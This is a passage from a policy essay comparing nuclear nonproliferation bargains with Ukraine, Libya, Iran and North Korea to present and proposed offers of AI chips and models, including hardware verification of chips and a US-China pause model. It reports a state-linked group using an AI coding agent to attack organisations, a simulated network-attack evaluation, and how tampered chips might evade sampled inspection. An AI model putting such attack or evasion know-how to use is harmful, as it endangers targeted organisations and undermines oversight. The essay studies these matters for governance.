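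Trump made matters worse the next day by taking "the Libya model" to mean the war of 2011. He seemed not to know about the 2003 agreement. "We decimated that country," he said, and he warned that the same would happen to North Korea if there was no deal, though he also promised that Kim Jong Un would stay in power if there was one. On 21 May Vice President Mike Pence said on Fox News that North Korea might end like Gaddafi's Libya. Asked whether that was a threat, he answered, "I think it's more of a fact." Another vice foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called Pence's remarks "ignorant and stupid". Trump cancelled the summit on 24 May but restored it within days.

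By the "Libya model", Bolton meant the way Libya had disarmed, but the North Koreans took it as a reference to Gaddafi's death. Bush's officials had advertised the Libyan deal as an example to others, yet mentioning it nearly stopped the 2018 summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un. The two sides also disagreed about the order of delivery. North Korea wanted to exchange one step for another, as Ukraine had done when it gave up warheads in return for fuel rods. It had far more to give up than Libya, with ten to twenty warheads, working plutonium and uranium plants and missiles that could carry the weapons. Trump and Kim met on 12 June 2018 and agreed on general aims. Their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal because they could not agree on how much of its programme North Korea should give up for how much sanctions relief. In September 2022 Kim declared that his country's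 nuclear status was "irreversible".

### The Iran deal and the attacks on Iran

Eight days before Kim Kye Gwan's statement, Trump had withdrawn the United States from its nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the agreement, which came into force in 2016, Iran kept its enrichment programme but accepted severe limits on it and close IAEA inspection in return for an end to many sanctions. In Spaniel's terms, Iran kept enough capability to give the other side a reason to continue its concessions. Iran was complying when Trump withdrew and reimposed the sanctions. American law allowed him to withdraw because Barack Obama had not submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty.

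Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded its permitted stock of enriched uranium, and it dropped most of the remaining restrictions in January 2020, days after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani. Talks on a new agreement began in April 2025. American negotiators demanded that Iran stop all uranium enrichment on its own soil, even for civilian use, which went well beyond the deal Trump had left. Iran rejected the offer on 9 June. Three days later the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel then bombed Iran for twelve days, and the United States also struck the main nuclear sites. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the agency.

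Iran and the United States were negotiating again when, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran on a much larger scale than before and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials gave several reasons for the war, including preventing an Iranian bomb and changing the government. A ceasefire began in April, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed on 8 July. They had not reached a settlement by early December.

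In March 2011 Iran's leaders criticised Gaddafi for giving up his programme and said they had been right to refuse to do the same. The attacks have strengthened the Iranians who want to go further. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense argument in November, in society as well as in government, even though the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack seem less likely for the time being. One senior member of parliament, Qashqavi, called withdrawal from the NPT a "serious national demand", according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that it would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided on one, according to *Fars* (2026), a summary of an Iranian news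 agency report in the Russian parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета. Members of parliament are freer to sound fierce than the people who would have to carry out the policy, and a threat to leave is also a bargaining tool.

Högklint blames the outcome mostly on American inconsistency, because one president abandoned a working agreement and, in his second term, asked for more than it had contained. That is persuasive about 2018, but by 2025 Iran had given other governments real grounds for alarm by enriching uranium well beyond what power reactors need and limiting what inspectors could see. Even so, Iran's leaders can point out that sanctions came back while they were keeping the deal and that Iran was bombed twice during negotiations, a record any future American offer has to overcome.

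### A review conference that could not mention it

The dispute over Iran also prevented agreement at the NPT Review Conference of April and May 2026, the third in a row to fail. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine.

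This time the conference president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, cut the text from 13 pages to eight over five drafts, then decided not to put it forward. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the last draft no longer mentioned North Korea and had weaker wording on legally binding negative security assurances, which non-nuclear states have requested for decades. So four years after the invasion of Ukraine, the members came close to agreeing on less written protection than some of them had proposed a few weeks earlier.

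Arms Control Association reporters found that the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals, although they disagreed bitterly about everything else. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also partly blames their reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the treaty's members hostage and said the world might have seen "the end of the relevancy" of the review process. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons and then used the meeting to distort the facts. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty and all its obligations remain in force, and no member left over the result. The next conference is due in 2031.

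### Russia breaks the Budapest Memorandum

Russian troops seized Crimea in late February 2014, and Russia annexed it in March. Russia then armed and reinforced separatists in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. These acts violated the first two clauses of the memorandum, on borders and the use of force. According to Högklint, Russia had already made it known in 2011, and the United States in 2013, that they did not consider the memorandum binding. Putin argued in March 2014 that if Ukraine had gone through a revolution, as its new leaders said, it was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing.

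After the Paris consultation that Russia's foreign minister skipped, the United States, Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia. The sanctions stopped well short of ending Russia's oil and gas sales, which would have hurt its economy most. Obama sent Ukraine money, training and equipment such as radars and vehicles but refused to send lethal weapons. The first American anti-tank missiles arrived only in 2018. Britain began training Ukrainian soldiers in 2015.

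Ukraine kept asking for the consultations that the memorandum provided for. On 19 February 2022, with Russian forces massed on the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine was calling for them "for the fourth time" and that this call would be its last. Hoffman reports that no meeting took place. Russia invaded on 24 February and the next day vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the attack. That April the UN General Assembly gave itself the right to meet and demand an explanation whenever a permanent member uses its veto. Giovannini welcomes this reform but does not consider it radical.

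The United States and Britain gave Ukraine far more help after Russia's 2022 invasion than after its 2014 one, including very large supplies of weapons, intelligence and money, and they imposed much heavier sanctions on Russia. Joe Biden ruled out sending American soldiers, and fear of a nuclear war with Russia was one of his main reasons. Russia's nuclear arsenal thus helped protect it from American military intervention when it broke a promise it had made in return for Ukraine's warheads.

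The United States and Britain kept to the text of the Budapest Memorandum, which did not oblige anyone to fight. They did much more than they had promised, but much less than a defence treaty would have required. Hoffman writes that Russia, also a guarantor, had violated every substantive commitment in the memorandum. That is a slight overstatement, because Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine but has not used them.

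On the Budapest Memorandum's thirtieth anniversary in December 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry called it "a monument to short-sightedness in strategic security decision-making" and said that Ukraine would accept no "alternatives, surrogates or substitutes" for full NATO membership. By then Ukraine had signed more than two dozen security agreements with individual states, which grew out of a promise the G7 made at Vilnius in 2023. The agreements provide for money, arms and training. Lithuania stated in its agreement that such commitments could not replace NATO membership.

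### How many Ukrainians want a bomb?

About 30 per cent of Ukrainians wanted to keep the Soviet nuclear weapons in mid-1994. In December 2024, 73 per cent told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that they favoured restoring the country's nuclear arsenal. The two polls asked different questions, and keeping existing warheads is much easier than building new ones, but the change is too large for the wording to explain.

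Most Ukrainians would like their country to have the bomb, but fewer choose it when a poll offers alternatives. In November 2024 the New Europe Center, a Ukrainian think tank, asked which security guarantee would be best for the country. Some 31.3 per cent chose developing nuclear weapons and 29.3 per cent chose gradual accession to NATO, effectively a tie. In the same weeks, the foreign ministry was asking for an alliance. Ukraine has stayed in the NPT and still has no plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel.

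### New guarantees for Ukraine, late 2026

The war in Ukraine was still going on in early December 2026, and the main question about any peace settlement was who would enforce it. On 10 November, representatives of the European Union, NATO, the United States, Ukraine and four large European countries met in Abu Dhabi and jointly called for credible security guarantees, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *EU, US and NATO press for Ukraine security guarantees* (2026).

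The governments involved do not agree on what would make a guarantee credible. The United States is offering protection outside NATO. Вуковић (2026) reports in *САД искључују слање војника и отварање војних база у Украјини*, for the Serbian newspaper Politika, that it has ruled out sending troops or opening bases, while European governments are considering a multinational force. Рублев and Фенин (2026) report in *Расторгнуть контакт*, for the Russian newspaper Izvestia, that Russia opposes foreign troops and any NATO presence in Ukraine. They add that the European Union has turned down a Russian proposal for direct consultations on security but still expects a place in the next round of talks.

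*The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, cites media reports that the American government wants a deal by January, before a new Congress that may be more generous to Ukraine takes over. On 4 December the national security advisers of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Britain met by video with Ukrainian, EU and NATO officials and spoke to Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner. They said they were "fully prepared" for talks with Russia and discussed post-war guarantees, according to The Brussels Times' *Ukraine peace talks urged* (2026).

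As in 1994, Ukraine is asking for a commitment to defend it, and the United States is looking for something less. This time Ukraine has a large army with years of combat experience, and European governments are discussing sending soldiers, which none of them did when Ukraine gave up its warheads. A European force could act as a tripwire, as American troops do in South Korea. But if it could deploy only with Russia's consent, Russia could block it.

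### Was disarming the mistake?

The simplest lesson from these events is that no state should give up a nuclear programme. After Gaddafi's death, Mira Rapp-Hooper and Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist famous for arguing that nuclear weapons make wars less likely, wrote that a dictator who wants to keep power "should also hold on to his nuclear weapons", in an article excerpted in The Week's *Libya's lesson for North Korea*. Hoffman thinks the inference "is not entirely wrong", since Libya, Iraq and Ukraine were attacked after disarming and North Korea, which kept its weapons, was not.

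The advice would have been little use to Gaddafi, because he had no nuclear weapons to keep. If he had refused the 2003 deal, he would probably have faced the 2011 revolt still under sanctions, with centrifuge parts rather than a bomb. He might not have lasted until 2011, since the Bush administration had evidence of the programme and had just invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. A finished bomb might well have kept NATO's aircraft away, but it could not have stopped Libyans from rebelling.

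Protection by another state could have served Gaddafi as well as a bomb. Bashar al-Assad of Syria also faced a revolt that began in 2011. He had no bomb, because Israel had destroyed his unfinished reactor in 2007, but Russia and Iran backed him, and he stayed in power until December 2024. Gaddafi had fallen out with most of the governments that might have vetoed the air war or sent him help.

Iraq is also a weak example, because its early concealment left many governments unsure that it had disarmed. Iraq's lesson is at least as much about failing to convince others as about disarming.

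Ukraine is the hardest case for defenders of disarmament. It gave up its warheads as agreed, and Russia, which received them, later invaded. But Ukraine could not launch the warheads, and building its own deterrent would have meant years of poverty, isolation and danger from Russia. If it had come through those years as a nuclear power, it would probably not have lost Crimea, but its foreign ministry had judged in 1993 that keeping the weapons would do more harm than good.

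North Korea's survival is limited evidence that nuclear weapons prevent invasion, because nobody invaded the country during the more than fifty years it went without one after the Korean War. Its artillery can reach Seoul, China is its ally, and American planners who studied an attack in 1994 expected terrible losses. Nuclear weapons have made an attack even less likely, but they do not prevent every kind of war. Ukraine sent troops into nuclear-armed Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months.

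Iran's experience is harder to fit into either argument, because it neither disarmed nor built a bomb. It came close enough to a weapon to frighten its enemies but could not deter them, and they attacked. Someone who believes nuclear weapons keep a state safe will conclude that Iran should have moved faster. One could equally conclude that a state is in the most danger just before it acquires a weapon, which would discourage most governments from starting.

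Governments' actions since 2011 fit the second conclusion better. No state is publicly known to have launched a new weapons programme in that time, though secret ones can take years to come to light, as Libya's did. Talk of nuclear weapons has increased. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said that his country would "without a doubt" get the bomb if Iran did. Days after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a former Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, suggested discussing the sharing of American nuclear weapons, and support for a bomb is high in South Korea. But the states that felt most exposed mainly sought stronger protection from allies. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, South Korea obtained a say in American nuclear planning, and Ukraine wants an alliance more than nuclear weapons.

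Libya's fate and the invasions of Ukraine did less damage to the idea of trading weapons for protection than to promises that require little of the patron. Governments now see little value in a promise to respect borders if the only penalty for breaking it is a meeting, so they ask for troops, treaties or early delivery of promised benefits. Patrons have found these harder to give. Hoffman wants defence commitments in place of assurances but would also accept a timetable for joining an alliance, and he admits that the Senate would be a severe obstacle.

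Such commitments would help a state in Ukraine's position, which fears a third country. They would not help Libya, Iran or North Korea, which feared an attack by the United States itself. The most the United States can do for such states is promise not to attack them, and the wars in Libya and Iran have made that promise so hard to believe.

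## What carries over to offers made to states over advanced AI?

Governments that no longer trust promises want something delivered early, and in artificial intelligence (AI) the United States can offer chips and models. Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips, and buyers in many countries need an American export licence to get them. American companies also build the strongest models, which customers abroad mostly use over the internet. The US government has begun to bargain with other governments over access to both the chips and the models.

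### Chips on conditions

In an early example from April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the rulers of the United Arab Emirates. The American and Emirati governments had helped shape the terms, because American officials feared that G42 would pass technology to China. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and accept security conditions in return for access to advanced chips through Microsoft's cloud computing service.

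The two governments signed a broader AI framework in May 2025. The UAE's largest benefit came on 10 July 2026, when the United States changed its export rules. The change, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies import AI chips without a licence and buy military items and commercial satellites on easier terms. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names G42 and Core42 among the approved companies, along with the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence for AI chips. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply for their status. The United States did not require Taiwan's nuclear institute to become American, though the institute had to let American officials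 review its research item by item.

The UAE earned its new export status partly through concessions unrelated to chip security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) links the status to Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and to a promise of matching investment in American data centres. Pakistan is an awkward precedent for combining technology controls with military cooperation, since Reagan needed its help in Afghanistan and kept paying it while it enriched uranium. If chips start to leak out of the UAE while the United States needs Emirati help against Iran, American officials will face a similar choice between enforcing the controls and keeping that help.

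The newest offer went to Qatar on 23 November 2026. The United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current name for AI in general. Up to 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Qatar must meet requirements on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks. At an even rate, about 12,000 chips would arrive each month, so the United States could stop deliveries if Qatar broke the terms, much as Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads if the reactor fuel had not come.

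Other countries have faced tighter controls. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November that requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. The rule also aims to stop companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, from training advanced models on American chips abroad, and it makes data centres check who owns their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already confirmed in guidance in May that such companies need a licence wherever they operate. The worry about diversion has some basis, as CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed and says that some of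 the chips may have gone to China.

The United States is also promoting its AI more widely. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports a State Department programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. For a separate exports programme, the government chose 19 companies to lead 33 consortia, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the exports programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would make anyway. A reward achieves very little when the recipient already wanted to do what it rewards, and the same selection problem affects the nuclear statistics.

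States that accept these deals give up Chinese suppliers, the freedom to resell chips and some control over their own data centres, but they do not have to stop developing advanced AI. The deals are therefore closer to a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, in which a state accepts inspections in return for reactors, than to the bargain with Libya.

### Proposals to pay for restraint

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a bargain closer to the nuclear one. An international body called the "Frontier AI Collaborative" would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to its members. Access to its safe technology could give countries an incentive to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use.

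O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the proposal's three commitments. Participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI to reduce its risks, share the benefits broadly, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as chips, to states that stayed out. The shared benefits would reward states for joining, and the supply restrictions would put pressure on those that hadn't.

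*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a suggestion by Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, that sharing may appeal to leading states that want a larger part of the world market. It also describes a scheme in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Drawing on international agreements on biosafety, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that rich countries also have reason to pay for careful use of AI in poor countries, because careless use there could harm rich countries.

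The same proposal includes a joint project of the United States and its allies to train a leading model on a shared cluster of chips. Citizens of partner states could then use the model over the internet from a central operator, or the project could give the model to a licensed company in each country to run there. The nuclear record suggests that this choice matters, because American help under Atoms for Peace gave India knowledge that it later used for a bomb. A recipient learns much less from internet access and is less able to build its own systems. But a government that receives only access loses the model entirely if the operator cuts it off.

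*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies more on threats. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper proposes that states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and also keep chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. The third part of the strategy is national competitiveness, which gives states a reason to sell AI to friendly states.

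*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the stricter proposals, would limit research on the most advanced AI until conditions no longer make it catastrophically dangerous, while allowing specific, safe uses such as self-driving cars. States could escalate to disrupting a violator's work. No government is publicly known to have offered another a reward for joining such an agreement.

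### How the terms compare

The table compares the nuclear bargains with present and proposed bargains for states that have no leading AI developer.

| Term of the bargain | Nuclear cases | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium, enriched uranium or launch codes | Advanced chips and the newest models |
| What the recipient gives up | A weapons programme or warheads | Today, Chinese suppliers and freedom to resell; in the proposals, training powerful models |
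| Civilian value forgone | Fairly small, since reactors can run on bought fuel | Small if the state can still use other countries' models, very large if it can't |
| Can outsiders check? | Warheads and declared plants, yes; secret plants, often not before the 1990s | Large data centres, probably; copied models and methods, hardly |
| Can the recipient go back? | Only over years | Quickly, if it keeps the chips |
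| Can the patron withdraw the reward? | Fuel and aid, over months or years | Model access, within hours; chips, only by stopping deliveries |
| Protection from attack | Troops and a nuclear umbrella for allies | No equivalent yet |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, and the comparison partly holds. Both are physical, both come through a few suppliers, and officials can count them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put the United States and China's combined share of computing power for the most advanced AI at about 90 per cent. But nobody can say how many chips make a state dangerous, whereas in 1975 an American official could tell South Korea's ambassador that 20 kg of plutonium meant about three bombs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that improvements in algorithms can reduce the computing power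 that risky training needs, so states would have to keep lowering any limit they agreed. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall from year to year in this way.

A state's loss would depend on what exactly it renounced. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish running AI models, which they think most countries can do under their own control, from training the strongest ones, which most can't. By their account, keeping up with the leaders costs two to three and a half times as much each year as the year before. A state that promised not to train such models but kept the right to run them would be like a country that buys reactor fuel and has no enrichment plant. Most states would lose as little by this promise as Kazakhstan lost by giving up missiles it could not launch. A patron would therefore have little reason to reward it. A promise would be worth more from a state with the money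 and engineers to break it, as South Korea's was.

Giving up AI altogether would be different, because a state can run its hospitals and factories without its own uranium plant but may not want to run them for long without AI that its competitors use.

Renunciation is also harder to make final with AI. Ukraine's warheads left by train, and Ukraine could not get them back. A trained model is a file, and someone who deletes it in front of inspectors may have kept a copy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects knowledge to spread even if companies guard their methods, with the open-source community perhaps several months behind the leaders. Latent capability meant engineers and a research reactor in the nuclear cases, but in AI it would include every chip a state had bought for ordinary business.

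### A reward that vanished in an evening

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not comply without disabling both models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that the government then lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

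Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or contractual remedy. The allies had not broken a promise. As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Like any penalty that a state can't avoid by complying, the order gave allies no reason to behave well and some reason to doubt later offers.

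A newly refuelled reactor runs for a year or more, so Taiwan would have had some time to negotiate if the United States had stopped its supplies. Access to an AI model can end the same day. Chips fall in between, because a country keeps the ones it has but will want newer ones as they age. This probably explains part of the appeal of the Gulf deals, since a government with chips in its own data centres can run whatever models it can get.

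The June order also shows how protection and reward overlap in AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the system did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that a few of the attacks succeeded. A nuclear umbrella would do little to deter such attacks, because a threat of nuclear retaliation for stolen files would not be believable and attackers can often hide who they are.

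A patron can help more by finding and fixing security flaws first. According to Anthropic, an early version of its strongest model discovered serious flaws, unaided, in all the major operating systems and web browsers. If so, a state with access to such a model can repair its systems before an attacker with a similar model finds the same flaws. This protection depends on the same access that the June order cut off. When American officials wanted to stop Park's French plant in 1975, they could threaten to withhold a reactor loan and leave the defence treaty alone. With AI, it is harder to withhold the reward without weakening the protection.

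Woodward and Rogoyski are measured about the danger, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They recommend that states without leading AI developers negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own infrastructure, keep openly available models in reserve, pool resources with neighbours, train people and improve ordinary security. Only the guarantees of access depend on a promise from a producer state.

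Larger attacks are more speculative. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might one day reveal where missile submarines are hiding or help destroy missiles in flight. If a rival could do that to the United States, the nuclear umbrella over South Korea would weaken too, and export licences would not make up for the loss.

### Could the chips check the promise?

Inspectors can see what a reprocessing plant produces, but they can't tell what a computer is calculating by looking at the building. One proposed answer is to build verification into the chip. *Part III* of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency, describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). Each AI chip would carry a second, small processor in a sealed enclosure. This guarantee processor could generate verifiable claims about what the chip had done, for instance that it took no part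 in a training run above an agreed size. It could also enforce rules on what the chip did next, and the device would disable itself if someone tampered with it.

The states involved would first have to trust the design. Suspicion would be reasonable, because people have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The states could examine an existing design, develop a new one together, or build in redundancy. With redundancy, two rival blocs would each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two gave different answers, so neither bloc could cheat through a hidden weakness in its own part.

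Next, an international body would watch production, with staff from each major bloc on site and random tests of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in a thousand to destruction or close to it. If an attacker slips *n* tampered chips into the supply and testers sample a share *p* of all chips, the chance that they pick at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one tampered chip is about 10 per cent if there are 100 of them, 63 per cent if there are 1,000 and 99 per cent if there are 5,000. This assumes that testing a tampered chip always reveals the tampering. The method would therefore work best against a large secret training project, which needs many chips. It would hardly ever catch a single bad device, and one may be enough to steal a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie add other safeguards, such as a register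 of chip factories and data centres, and tips from national intelligence agencies, which also send the IAEA tips about suspect nuclear sites.

Baker's history of nuclear inspections gives some grounds for optimism. The strongest system in each of three fields (non-proliferation, American-Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans) has had no known major failure. Each grew out of a weaker system, and these earlier systems missed some violations. Baker estimates that inspecting large-scale training in data centres might cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear plants, or less. But someone must first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and existing chips without guarantee processors would also need to be registered.

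For a small state, the larger attraction might be protection from its patron. If a chip kept working as long as its owner followed agreed rules, and the patron could not change those rules alone, the patron could not suddenly make the chip useless. Aarne and Petrie consider agreements in which changing the rules would require the consent of several approvers, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. Ukraine had no such mechanism to hold Russia to its promise to respect Ukrainian borders.

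The guarantee processor could make matters worse if the patron controlled it. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the processor, it might exploit the operating licence to restrict the other's chips. A state that bought such chips could lose the use of them, just as it could lose access to AI provided over the internet. No processor can force a patron to sell the next generation of chips or to help a state under attack.

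### Seven months of lead against years of dependence

The United States leads in AI, but not by much. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have been seven months behind the leading American models on average since 2023. Some of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined one of these, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it in six or seven. Both countries have released newer models since, so these results only measure the gap that summer.

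A patron whose AI is only months ahead has limited power over states that can wait. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to the United States because they needed fuel, credit and defence that they could not replace in time. A ministry that wants AI for paperwork or teaching can replace an American model with a slightly older free one. The gap would matter most in defending its networks, because attackers may have the newest model.

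Open Chinese models offer states an alternative supplier, as France did for Park in 1975. The United States was able to persuade Giscard to stop, partly because he wanted American help with missiles. It has less to offer China for withholding free models from third countries. Woodward and Rogoyski find these models more capable, but also more vulnerable to political decisions, than people commonly assume. China could stop releasing them, and a patron could make its rewards depend on refusing them, as the United States did with G42's Chinese equipment.

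Chips give the United States more leverage, because even a free model needs chips to run. Scarce supply mattered more than wealth in the nuclear cases, so American leverage over chips most resembles the leverage it had then. That leverage may shrink as China builds up its own chip industry, as American leverage over reactors did when other exporters took a larger share of the market.

States without leading AI developers would want different things from an offer. South Korea, Japan and several European countries have engineers, industry and an American defence commitment, and could plausibly build strong models. Like Park, they would want evidence that their patron would still be there later, and chips alone would not provide it. The Gulf states look more like Kazakhstan in 1994. They have energy and capital but depend on outsiders for the technology, and foreign investment is much of what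 they are bargaining for.

Nazarbayev hoped that American companies would be Kazakhstan's main guarantee. The Qatari deal could work similarly, since two thirds of the chips may go to data centres that American companies operate. An attack on those centres would harm American business, which gives the United States a reason to object but does not oblige it to act. The centres may also attract attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to consider striking data centres that support a bid for AI dominance.

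### China can't be a recipient

China has its own leading AI developers, a growing chip industry and nuclear weapons. The United States can't offer to protect China, because it is the country China most needs protection from. Libya, Iran and North Korea were in the same position, but China could do far more damage if it retaliated.

Some argue that a large enough American lead in AI would let the United States impose its terms on China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for a version of this view. According to the paper, he seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese preventive war, and then either frighten China into accepting an American safety regime or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. The paper adds that an American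 monopoly could empower dictators within the United States.

The nuclear precedent is discouraging. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, a much longer lead than seven months. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

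An offer to China would have to be an exchange between rivals, in which each side holds back because the other does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI development, which either might secretly break. Both are better off if both pause, but a country that pauses alone is left exposed. The agreement holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

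The time a secret project would need shrinks during the pause if chips keep accumulating. Suppose the project would need twelve months on the chips a country has at the start, and the country's stock of chips doubles every year for ordinary commercial reasons. After one year the project would need about six months, and after two years about three. If the other country needs four months to notice and respond, the agreement stops being safe after roughly nineteen months, even though nobody has cheated. The Iran deal addressed a similar problem by limiting centrifuges and enriched uranium. An AI deal would probably have to limit chips as well as training.

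In the model, time also runs out faster when the two countries are more alike. A cheater that starts out equal has no gap to close, so the agreement holds only if a small lead would not be decisive. China's closeness to the United States in AI therefore makes a deal harder to keep, though it may also make one easier to reach. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a gain in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the American and Chinese governments have reached that point over AI.

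*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends steps that states could take before a deal, such as tracking AI hardware and telling each other where their large data centres are. The superpowers went further during the Cold War, when they agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state might commit itself not to misuse its AI, partly to reduce the risk of a preventive attack. It leaves open the technical problem of proving to another country that an AI system has the properties its owner claims. Until someone solves that problem, pledges between the United States and China would rest on trust.

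Small rewards might help between rivals. Ding's study of nuclear safety, which Hatz reviews, covers American attempts to share safety technology with Russia and China. Simple measures were easier to share. Complicated ones needed close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. AI safety methods will probably include both kinds.

### The case against the analogy

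Many specialists think that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons for AI and lists the main objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably.

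These objections are strongest against plans to copy the NPT, but they also weaken the comparison of offers, some more than others. Because AI is useful for so many purposes, a state would lose more by renouncing it, and the acceptance formula can account for this by setting a larger loss against the reward. Private ownership is a bigger difference. Governments ran the nuclear programmes in South Korea, Taiwan and Libya and could close them, whereas a government bargaining over AI may be promising access to a model it does not own, or restraint by companies that could move abroad.

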